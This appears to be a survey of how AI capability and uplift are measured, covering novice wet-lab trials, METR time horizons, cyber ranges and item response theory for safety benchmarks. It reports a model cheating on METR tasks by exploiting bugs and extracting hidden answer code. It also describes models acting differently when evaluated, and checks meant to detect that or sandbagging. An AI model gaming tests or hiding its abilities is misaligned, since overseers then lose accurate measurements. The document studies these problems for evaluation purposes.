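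Cell culture may stand out more because of its difficulty than because AI was especially helpful with it. With AI, the odds of success were about 1.8 times as high in cell culture, 1.7 times in virus production and 1.6 times in RNA measurement. These effects are similar, but where few people succeeded, they produced gaps of only four to six percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

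But difficulty doesn't fully explain the results. The AI group did slightly worse at cloning, and in its chat logs the models often recommended the wrong materials. Active Site had expected the opposite pattern, with a gain of 27 points in cloning and only 5 in cell culture.

SecureBio and RAND later reanalysed the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reports that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. It also shows that models' advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. The reanalysis doesn't measure how novices would do with the newer models, but it is a reason not to apply the 2025 result to those models.

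The pipetting task was at the easy end of the trial, and more than three quarters of each group eventually passed it. The groups differed more clearly in speed than in success rate. The median time to success was two days with AI and three without, and those who succeeded typically needed five attempts with AI and eight without. One statistical test of the times favoured the AI group (P = 0.016), but a comparison of average time to success showed no clear difference (P = 0.36). The evidence is mixed, but time and number of attempts can still vary when most participants pass.

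### Counting steps instead of completions

Recording how far each person got reduces the floor effect. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after pipetting into 22 steps, such as starting the task, requesting the right materials and producing a first usable result. A larger share of the AI group reached each step except the final step of cloning.

If AI had no effect and every step were an independent coin toss, a lead on at least 21 of 22 steps would occur about once in 180,000 trials. But the steps are far from independent, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four, and the same people worked on all the tasks. If chance put more capable people in the AI group, that group could lead on almost every step.

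Hong and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that counts each person once per task, by the furthest step they reached. Under this model, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. This is moderate evidence of a benefit, and much less striking than 21 out of 22.

A standard approximation shows why steps can help so much. Suppose AI multiplies the odds of getting past every stage by the same factor, OR. For 80% power at 5% significance, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

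n = 6 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / [(ln OR)² × (1 − Σp³)],

where p is the share of all participants who finish at a given stage, and the sum covers all the stages. If the only outcomes are success and failure and about 9.5% of people succeed, detecting a doubling takes about 380 people per group, close to the earlier figure of 400. If people are spread evenly over five stages, it takes about 100. With Active Site's numbers and its one-sided test, the chance of detecting a doubling would rise from 36% to nearly 80%. The gain is smaller if most people get stuck at the same stage.

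The steps also have to be easier than the full task, because a milestone that people can skip on the way to success gives little information about partial progress. Active Site had registered one milestone per task in advance, and the AI group was ahead on three of the four. On the fourth, for virus production, 13.0% of participants with AI and 13.2% of those without reached the milestone. But 18.2% of the AI group succeeded at the task itself, so the milestone was harder to reach than success. Active Site had lowered the threshold for success to a fifth of its original level before anyone analysing the data knew who was in which group, but it had not chosen the milestone to match.

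Some steps also matter more than others. In cloning, the AI group made its first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate. AI may have made people readier to request materials without making them more likely to request the right ones. A step count is most useful when the test writers can explain why each step brings a person closer to finishing.

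### What the pooled estimate supports

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allows for differences in task difficulty and participant skill. They estimate that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This estimate is for a hypothetical new task, so its interval includes uncertainty about how much AI's effect varies from task to task. For the three central tasks in the trial, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

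Under the model, there is an 85.5% probability that AI would help at all on the typical task. A modest benefit is therefore more likely than no benefit, but the trial doesn't establish one. The trial makes a large effect unlikely, since the model's probability of an effect above 2.62 is only about 2.5%.

Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after low completion rates left the planned one with too little power, so it deserves less weight than a planned analysis would. They also warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. The trial left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and its participants had only four hours of training in using AI. More practised users with newer models or automated equipment might gain more.

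### The computer-based trial by Scale AI and SecureBio

Scale AI, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, ran a trial with SecureBio in which novices worked only on computers. Zhang and colleagues published the findings in the same month as Active Site's results. The trial covered eight sets of biology tasks, and novices could take up to 13 hours on the longest.

Ten people without science backgrounds took the six written sets, alternating between working with and without AI. This design cancels out much of the variation between individuals. Another 47 people, who had science backgrounds and programming experience, took the two sets of coding and design tasks. Most did a single task, either with or without AI.

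AI improved scores on seven of the eight sets. Novices averaged 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it on the Virology Capabilities Test, and 41.3% with AI and 10.4% without it on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. Novices with AI outscored the experts on both tests but scored below them on the molecular biology test, averaging 25.3%.

Low completion rates explain only part of the large difference from the laboratory trial. In a written test, a novice can submit a model's answer without understanding it. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice, and on the molecular biology test they averaged 49.2% alone. In a laboratory, someone has to notice when the advice is wrong and then carry out the work.

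### What "4.16 times" means

Zhang and colleagues' headline result is that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate", with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They also report that adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is about 3.4 times as high.

The two figures differ because the interval is for an odds ratio, which is the odds of a correct answer with AI divided by the odds without it. At 5% accuracy the odds are 0.05/0.95, or 0.053, and at 17% they are 0.205. Their ratio is 3.9. Rounding could explain the difference between 3.9 and 4.16, since accuracies of 4.8% and 17.3% would give 4.15. The 4.16 is therefore almost certainly an odds ratio too.

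If accuracy without AI is 5%, the ends of the interval correspond to accuracies with AI of about 12% and 27%, or 2.4 and 5.3 times as high. Even the low end is a substantial improvement. The wording matters more on easier tests. If novices without AI scored 50%, an odds ratio of 4.16 would raise their score to about 81%, only 1.6 times as high.

### A mid-range score that separates nobody

The exception among the eight sets was Long-Form Virology, a design exercise. People without AI averaged 58.2% and people with AI 53.4%, which Zhang and colleagues treat as statistically similar. Neither average is near the floor or the ceiling, so those effects can't explain why AI made no visible difference.

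The organisers gave every participant the key scientific paper, so nobody had to find it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this was the part of the task where AI would have helped most. The models didn't receive a copy of the paper, and some refused requests. The organisers also accidentally left out a required section of the instructions.

Few people took the exercise, so a moderate benefit could also have gone unnoticed. Even so, a mid-range average shows only that scores have room to differ, not that the task depends on the help being tested. For example, a trial that had everyone type out a long document might produce mid-range scores for speed, but AI advice about virology would not change them.

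### The ceiling on uplift ratios

If a share c of people succeed without AI and a share a succeed with it, the uplift ratio is a/c. Because a can't exceed 1, the ratio can't exceed 1/c. The same limit applies to average scores that stop at 100%:

| Task | Without AI | With AI | Difference in points | Ratio | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | +22.6 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
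| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | +30.9 | 4.0 | 9.6 |
| One ABC-Bench coding task | 16.7% | 77.8% | +61.1 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | +13.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

AI helped most on the Virology Capabilities Test when measured by ratio, and most on the coding task, where most people with AI succeeded, when measured by difference. The virology test's low starting score allows a higher ratio. With a starting score of 50%, the same 22.6-point lead would give a ratio of only 1.45.

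In cell culture, even an AI that made every novice succeed could not have doubled the success rate. This kind of upper limit also makes it awkward to pool ratios across tasks. Active Site's estimate of 1.42 is higher than the maximum ratio for the pipetting task, which is 1.29. Hong and colleagues partly avoided the problem by fitting their model to odds, which have no upper limit, and then converting the results to ratios.

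A faulty marking scheme lowers the limit further. If a flawless answer can earn only 90%, the highest possible ratio is 0.9/c.

### Anthropic's threshold in the acquisition trial

A developer that sets a threshold as a ratio can run into this limit. Anthropic ran several trials in which people wrote plans for acquiring a bioweapon, either with the internet alone or with a version of Claude without safeguards. It chose the internet for comparison because it is the most accessible alternative to AI. According to the Future of Life Institute, participants in the Claude Opus 4 trial came from two contractors, SepalAI and Mercor, and had up to two days. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a rubric covering the key steps.

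Ho and Berg object to the trial's fivefold threshold because of this limit. The internet group scored 25%, so another group could score at most four times as high, unless the scale went above 100%.

Anthropic's system card also gave the threshold as a "raw uplift" of 0.8, without a clear explanation of how this related to the fivefold figure. Ho and Berg guessed that raw uplift meant

(score with AI − score without AI)/(score with AI).

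Setting this equal to 0.8 gives a ratio of 5, which fits their guess. They thought a simple difference between the two scores would be a more natural reading. But a difference of 0.8 above a score of 25% would require a score of 105%. The threshold can't be reached under either reading, because scores can't exceed 100%.

A fivefold threshold is reachable on such a scale only if the internet group scores 20% or less. With groups of 8 to 10 people, nobody could be sure of that beforehand. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of ten people would have an error bar of about 12 points either side. If the internet group had scored 13% instead of 25%, the AI group would have needed 65% to reach the threshold. If the internet group had scored 37%, the AI group would have needed 185%. How hard it is to reach a ratio threshold can therefore depend heavily on which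 few people happen to be in the control group.

Anthropic could avoid this by requiring both a minimum score for the AI group and a minimum lead over the internet group, such as 80% and 30 points. With those thresholds, the AI group could meet both conditions as long as the internet group scored no more than 70%.

### Ratios, differences and odds ratios

An odds ratio has no ceiling, but the same odds ratio can describe very different practical effects. The next table shows what happens when AI doubles the odds of success, and how many people each group needs for an 80% chance of detecting the change at 5% significance:

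| Success without AI | Success with AI | Ratio | Difference in points | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0% | 2.0 | 1.0 | about 2,400 |
| 6.6% | 12.3% | 1.9 | 5.8 | about 400 |
| 25% | 40.0% | 1.6 | 15.0 | about 150 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 1.3 | 16.7 | about 130 |
| 95% | 97.4% | 1.03 | 2.4 | about 960 |

Near the floor, the success ratio and the odds ratio are almost equal, and both can make a small gain look large. Near the ceiling, the success ratio stays close to 1 however much the AI helps. Comparing failure rates is more informative there. In the last row, they fall from 5% to 2.6%. The difference in percentage points is small at both ends, and trials have to be much larger to detect it.

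The difference in success rates is the most direct measure for estimating harm. If 1,000 people attempt something and AI raises their success rate from 1% to 2%, ten more succeed. If it raises the rate from 50% to 66.7%, 167 more succeed.

However, a trial uses a stand-in task, and a real attack would probably have a different success rate. Suppose AI raises success from 50% to 66.7% in a trial, and 1% of people would succeed at the real task without AI. If the ratio between the two success rates is the same for the real task, AI raises the real success rate to 1.3%. If the odds ratio is the same, the rate rises to 2.0%, and if the difference is the same, it rises to 17.7%. The highest prediction is more than 13 times the lowest, and nobody can test them against real attacks. Trial organisers should therefore publish the number of successes and participants in each group, so that readers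 can calculate all three measures.

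## 2025 and 2026: long-task tests with too few hard tasks

A long-task test gives a model software tools and a job with many steps, such as repairing a program or breaking into a simulated computer network. Blind guessing scores close to zero. In a capture-the-flag challenge, for example, the model has to find a secret string of text on a target system. If the string is ten random letters, a guess succeeds about once in 140 trillion attempts.

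Weak models are still hard to rank. If a test counts only completed tasks, a model that gets through nine of ten steps scores zero, the same as one that fails at the first. It is also expensive to make tasks that the strongest models fail. METR pays programmers to do its tasks so it can measure how long they take people, and Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

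A set of tasks can go from too hard to nearly solved in about a year. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, sorts its hacking challenges by the experience they require. Before April 2025, no model could complete an expert-level challenge. About a year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts at expert-level challenges, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Earlier progress was visible only on easier challenges. Success on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

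### How METR fits a time horizon

METR avoids the floor by mixing very short tasks with long ones. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's main measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to complete tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works. GPT-2, from 2019, has a horizon of about two seconds, and GPT-5 about three hours.

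METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. Each model then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of four hours and a β of 1, a model would complete 80% of one-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. This is the curve from item response theory again, with the logarithm of t as the difficulty.

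The curve describes an average over tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most probable, which works only if the model solves some tasks and fails others. Suppose a test has just five tasks, each taking a person 20 hours, and β is fixed at 1:

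| Tasks solved | Best estimate of the time horizon |
|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | As short as possible |
| 1 of 5 | 5 hours |
| 2 of 5 | 13 hours |
| 3 of 5 | 30 hours |
| 4 of 5 | 80 hours |
| 5 of 5 | As long as possible |

If the model solves all five, a horizon of 1,000 hours fits the results better than one of 100, and 10,000 fits better still. Even when the model still fails some of them, one extra success raises the estimate from 30 hours to 80. METR's estimates are steadier because many shorter tasks also constrain the curve, but they have the same weakness for models near the top of the suite.

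### Five tasks of sixteen hours or more

In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31. The change lowered the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the others.

The new suite soon had too few tasks hard enough for the latest models, too. METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March and reported a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

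The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was already very uncertain, at 12 hours with an interval from 5 to 66. METR's Joel Becker, who recalled the estimate as about 14.5 hours, told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved it to something like 8 or 20.

Choices in the analysis matter as well. In a note from March 2026, METR (2026) recalculated the figure for Opus 4.6 in several ways:

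| Analysis | 50% time horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12.0 hours |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as solved | about 9 hours |
| Rough correction for errors in the human times | 7.6 hours |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7.2 hours |

The second row is strange because giving the model better results shortens its time horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the curve can fit those failures only by falling slowly, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Failures on very long tasks would correct this, but the suite has no tasks over 30 hours. METR's figures imply that the standard curve gives Opus 4.6 about a 37% chance of completing even a 30-hour task.

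The drop in the last row comes almost entirely from a handful of public AI research engineering tasks. Opus 4.6 solved four of them far more often than Opus 4.5 did. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on them, and METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

METR says its suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best publicly known ones, which is plausible. By the sample-size formula used for question sets, about 12 independent tasks are enough to distinguish a model that solves half of them from one that solves 95%, and METR has 31 long tasks. Distinguishing 80% from 95% would take about 72 tasks. The suite could therefore detect a large improvement, but it probably couldn't rank two models that both solve most of the long tasks.

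Equal multiples of the time horizon aren't equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks with 26 models and estimated from the data how a task's difficulty for a model depends on the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

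### One model with three time horizons

A task that nobody can guess may still be open to cheating. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited bugs in the test environment or used strategies that the task forbade. In one task it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup, and the time horizon depended on how it scored those attempts:

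| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Counting the attempts as failures may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, although finding a bug in the test is a skill that matters for hacking. Discarding them left no data for several of the long tasks that METR most needed.

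METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded from other test scores supplied by OpenAI, and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that the model could not fully automate AI research. Those are reasonable grounds, but a trend is weak evidence about a model that departs from it.

METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November 2026. The update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review. One new task asked models to design AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. A task this hard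 raises the test's ceiling but leaves every model at the floor, unless the graders also score partial success.

### Hacking challenges that models have solved

Models now solve nearly all the challenges in several of the shorter hacking tests. A Stanford-led team published one such test, Cybench, in 2024, with 40 capture-the-flag challenges from four competitions. The fastest human teams took almost 25 hours to solve the hardest challenge, and the models of 2024 solved only challenges that human teams had solved within 11 minutes. In its February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that the model solved essentially all the Cybench challenges the company ran, and called its cyber tests saturated.

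For that result, a challenge counted as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of 30 attempts. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would meet that standard about 96% of the time. The success rate per attempt can therefore still separate models that score close to 100% under the 30-attempt rule.

Google DeepMind used even smaller sets. According to its November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, the model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set (Wilson interval 65% to 99%) and none of 13 in a newer one (0% to 23%). The company had replaced a test near its ceiling with one at its floor. The new set helped rule out a higher level of ability, but it couldn't show whether Gemini 3 Pro was better than its predecessor if that model also solved none.

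In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI keeps one of its older suites usable by letting each model process only 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per task. Only six tasks in the suite take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Without the limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate time horizons.

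The limit of 2.5 million tokens makes it possible to compare models released years apart. But an attacker can use more tokens than that, so a low score under the limit is poor evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model attacks over many steps. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that the whole attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version finished it in 6 of 10, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

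The difference between the earlier version's three successes in ten attempts and the later version's six is not statistically reliable. If both versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance with a probability of about 0.37 (two-sided Fisher's exact test). The later version would have needed nine successes for a significant result. If the true success rates are 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 40 attempts with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

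The later version is probably better, because it also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished that range before. The doubling on The Last Ones adds little evidence of improvement.

Counting steps gives a finer scale than counting completions, as it did in Active Site's trial with novices. Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones in ten attempts, but it completed 16 steps on average. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished three of its ten attempts. The difference in completions alone gives a P-value of 0.21. The step counts would probably give stronger evidence, with a P-value of about 0.06 assuming a standard deviation of about 5 steps among each model's unfinished attempts.

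Three of Mythos Preview's attempts reached all 32 steps. Given the model's overall average, the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly more than Opus 4.6, so most of the difference between the two models comes from those three attempts. Perhaps there is an obstacle around the middle of the attack, and a model that gets past it usually finishes.

Models also have to complete the steps in order, so an early obstacle can hide their ability to do later ones. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, which focuses on industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, and AISI warned that the failure did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. Testers could check this by starting some attempts beyond the obstacle.

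### Thresholds after the challenges were solved

Once models had solved the challenges, developers faced the same problem they already had in biology, where a high score did not show that a model was dangerous. Anthropic's safety policy set no formal threshold for cyber capabilities, so Opus 4.6 triggered no particular protections when it saturated Cybench. Anthropic relied more on its own experts' observations and said it would invest in harder tests. Google DeepMind used its newer challenges and judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's threshold for serious cyber risk.

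OpenAI defines its "High" threshold by what a model could do for an attacker, such as automating a whole operation against reasonably well-defended targets. It treats good results on hacking challenges and simulated networks as necessary but not sufficient for that level. This definition matches the danger better than a Cybench score, but testing whether a model meets it requires targets that have defences.

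AISI's early ranges were undefended. After testing Mythos Preview in April 2026, AISI predicted that such ranges would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the most capable models, and it began building harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted route in. AISI spent five months on it and expected no model released in 2026 to succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

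By early December, GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 of its attempts at the range and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The range therefore clearly separates the older model from the newer two, but success rates can't separate the two Astra models.

Time and cost can still distinguish between models. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per successful attempt for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Cost also matters because an attacker with a cheaper model can try more targets.

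The perfect scores are weaker evidence about real attacks than they appear. A setup error let the models skip part of the intended task by reaching internal systems that AISI had meant to protect. No human defenders were watching, and the models ran without their usual safeguards. A range with an active security team would be harder and might bring scores back below the maximum.

### Three tasks in biology

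*ABC-Bench* has the same shortage of tasks in biology. It tests eight models on only three tasks, with ten runs of each. Biologists with programming experience spent 175 hours on the same tasks to provide a baseline:

| Task | Experts | Average expert score | Models with a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA fragments | 12 | 33% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Programming a laboratory robot | 9 | 20% | Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
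| Getting past the screening of DNA orders | 13 | 22% | None reported |

The robot task no longer separates the two best models. The perfect score for fragment design is less impressive than it looks, because *ABC-Bench* excludes refusals from the score and Opus 4.6 refused more than half of that task.

Models did worst on the screening task, which has no published procedure to follow, so it leaves the most room for future models to improve. But three of the eight models refused it every time, and a fourth refused it more than 90% of the time. The task best able to separate strong models therefore gives usable scores for only four of the eight models.

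The expert baseline may also understate what biologists know. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* notes that all three tasks required programming, the skill in which models most consistently outpaced the experts. A biologist may have known what to do and still lost marks for faulty code. SecureBio suggests that the screening task may be the most relevant of the three to biosecurity, because it depends more on biological creativity and the experts were most competitive on it.

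## 2026: finding the questions that still separate frontier models

A nearly saturated test can still contain questions on which strong models differ. These differences are hard to see in the total score if, for example, every model passes ninety questions and some models fail the other ten. Testers can find such questions by analysing the answers one question at a time. Exam designers have long done this, and in 2026 several groups applied their methods to AI safety tests and to tests of biology knowledge that could be used for weapons.

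### Two statistics for each question

The simplest item analysis needs only a record of which models got which questions right. For each question, a tester calculates the share of models that answered correctly and the item–rest correlation, which is the correlation across models between success on that question and the score on all the others. Including the question in that score would inflate the correlation.

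Suppose eight models take a test, and their scores on the other questions are evenly spaced. Three questions might look like this:

| Question | Weaker four models | Stronger four models | Share correct | Item–rest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated | 4 right | 4 right | 100% | None, since no model differs |
| Useful | 1 right | 3 right | 50% | 0.76 |
| Suspect | 3 right | 1 right | 50% | −0.65 |

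The correlation distinguishes the useful question from the suspect one, which the share of correct answers can't do. Weaker models did better on the suspect question, perhaps because the answer key is wrong or the wording is ambiguous. With only eight models, though, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.71 to be significant at the 5% level, so −0.65 is a reason to reread the question but not to delete it.

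*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) reports that, among 66 models from before November 2023, one MMLU question had a correlation of 0.84 with the rest of the test, while two others had correlations near or below zero. Some models with high overall scores did worse on those two questions than weaker models did. The paper also analysed 72 models from after June 2024 on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Fewer of these questions had low correlations than in MMLU, but many were already very easy for the newer models. A test can therefore become too easy even if its writers have removed many of the bad questions.

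### Adding guessing to the curve

Item response theory replaces these two statistics with a curve for each question. The three-parameter model, which allows for guessing, is

P = c + (1 − c)/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

P is the probability of a correct answer, θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty on the same scale. Harder questions have a higher b and a lower share of correct answers. The discrimination a sets how steeply P rises as ability passes b. The floor c is the value of P for a test-taker with very little ability, which is 0.25 for a four-option question without clues.

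The question's information, which measures how much one answer narrows the estimate of θ, is

I = a²((P − c)/(1 − c))²(1 − P)/P.

Information adds up across questions, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. With a = 1, the figures for a single question are:

| Ability compared with difficulty | Question nobody can guess | Four-option question |
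|---|---|---|
| 2 units below | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Equal | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 2 units above | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 4 units above | 0.02 | 0.01 |

A question that nobody can guess provides the most information, 0.25, for test-takers who have a 50% chance of answering it correctly. A four-option question provides at most about 0.15, for test-takers who have about a 68% chance. Guessing removes the largest share of the information when the question is too hard for the test-taker, because most correct answers are then lucky. For a test-taker whose ability is two units below the question's difficulty, a four-option question provides only about a quarter as much information as one that nobody can guess.

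A standard error of 0.2 requires total information of 25. That takes 100 questions of ideal difficulty if the answers can't be guessed, or about 160 if each question has four options. It takes about 900 four-option questions if they are two units too hard, and about 1,900 if they are four units too easy. Floor and ceiling effects are therefore both shortages of information at the ability being measured.

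Because information rises with the square of a, a few highly discriminating questions can provide more information than many ordinary ones, but over a narrower range of ability. Without guessing, a question with a = 2 provides four times as much information at its own difficulty as one with a = 1, but less at abilities two units away.

The tester estimates a, b and θ by finding the values that make the observed answers most probable. The tester also fixes the scale by convention, for example by giving the sampled models an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

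*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) added a fourth parameter, the probability that an arbitrarily strong model matches the answer key. If the data fit better when this probability is zero than when it is one, the key is probably wrong. Across seven general benchmarks and 114 models, 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had wrong keys, according to a language model that weighed the assessments of several others. Land and Bikel did not rely on that judge for GPQA, whose questions require expert knowledge.

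### RAND's study of biology tests

In an August 2026 study for RAND, Ellison and colleagues applied item response theory to dual-use biology benchmarks to examine what the data can reveal about new AI capabilities. These benchmarks test knowledge that could serve both legitimate research and weapons. The researchers found that many tasks no longer separate current models, but some still do. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, are relevant to real-world risks.

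Part of this pattern would appear with tasks on any subject. Scores barely rise with ability near the top of the curve, so once models have mastered the easy tasks, further progress can show up only on the hard ones.

The overlap between difficulty and risk is the more interesting finding, because the hardest tasks could have been trivia that would never help an attacker. The study therefore weighs against the view that models are improving only on questions that don't matter. But the tasks' relevance to risk is still a theoretical judgement. The discrimination statistics can't confirm it, because they measure how well a task separates models, not whether success on it brings anyone closer to a weapon.

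### Two large studies of safe behaviour

Item analysis works best with many test-takers. The two most informative studies of its performance on AI safety tests mainly measure safe behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, rather than dangerous capability. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,255 items from eight benchmarks, with up to 192 models. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) analysed six benchmarks, with 29 to 82 models each.

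A model that knows a lot about pathogens can score well on such benchmarks by refusing to discuss them. The results are therefore almost no evidence of which models could help an attacker, but they show what the statistics can and can't do.

On one benchmark of 1,000 hostile dialogues, 67 of 77 models behaved safely more than 95% of the time. Spagliardi and colleagues estimated the abilities of these 67 models at between 1.19 and 6.06, and models scoring 95.7% and 99.9% were nearly five units apart. They say the estimates add resolution where the raw scores saturate.

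This spread is less informative than it looks. A score of 99.9% means one unsafe reply in 1,000, and 95.7% means 43. If every dialogue were equally difficult and a were 1, the standard error of the ability estimate would be about 0.16 for the model with 43 failures and 1.0 for the model with one. The curve stretches random error at the top of the scale along with the differences between models. It is legitimate to give more weight to the more discriminating dialogues, but doing so can't create differences between models that gave the same answers.

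Spagliardi and colleagues also included one hazard test, the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. They scored a correct answer as unsafe because it shows hazardous knowledge. Of the six benchmarks, this one had the questions that varied most in how well they discriminated between models, and a few questions provided most of the information that separated the 29 models tested on it.

They also report that no model had a safety score above 95% on WMDP, and take this as a sign that the test is less prone to ceiling effects. But blind guessing on four-option questions would earn a safety score of only about 75%. The safety score falls as accuracy rises, so the strongest models would bunch at the bottom of the scale. Their two-parameter curve also leaves out guessing, so it assumes that a weak enough model would get almost every question wrong.

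Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether their statistical model needed a guessing parameter, c. Adding it improved the fit on only one of their eight benchmarks by one common measure, and on none by a stricter measure. Their benchmarks score written replies, so AI models can't gain points by guessing among options. This is a good reason to leave c out for those benchmarks, but not for a four-option hazard test.

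### Checking whether the pattern of answers makes sense

Once testers have estimated the difficulty of each question, they can check whether a model's answers fit its overall ability. A model that fails easy questions while passing hard ones has an improbable pattern of answers, even if its total score is ordinary. Psychologists use checks of this kind, called person-fit statistics, to look for cheating and careless answering.

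Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible, either on every question or only on some. They set the check so that it would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models. It detected 90% of runs in which a model changed its behaviour only in its weakest category, and 97% of runs in which a trigger phrase caused the change. It detected only 35% of runs in which the model changed its behaviour on every question, because the results looked like those of an ordinary model with a different ability.

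Comparing a model with its own earlier results was better at detecting uniform changes. A 40-question retest caught 84% of them. This method needs reliable earlier results, which a newly trained model may not have.

The same idea could help detect a model that hides its knowledge on a hazard test, for example by failing easy virology questions while solving hard ones. It would not catch a model that answered every four-option question at random, because a model with very low ability should produce the same pattern. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also used only instructions to change the models' behaviour, and a model trained to evade the check might be harder to catch.

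### Choosing each question from the previous answers

Adaptive testing uses the estimates to avoid uninformative questions. The tester starts with a guess at the model's ability and asks the question that is most informative at that level. After marking the answer, the tester updates the guess and chooses the next question in the same way, until the budget runs out.

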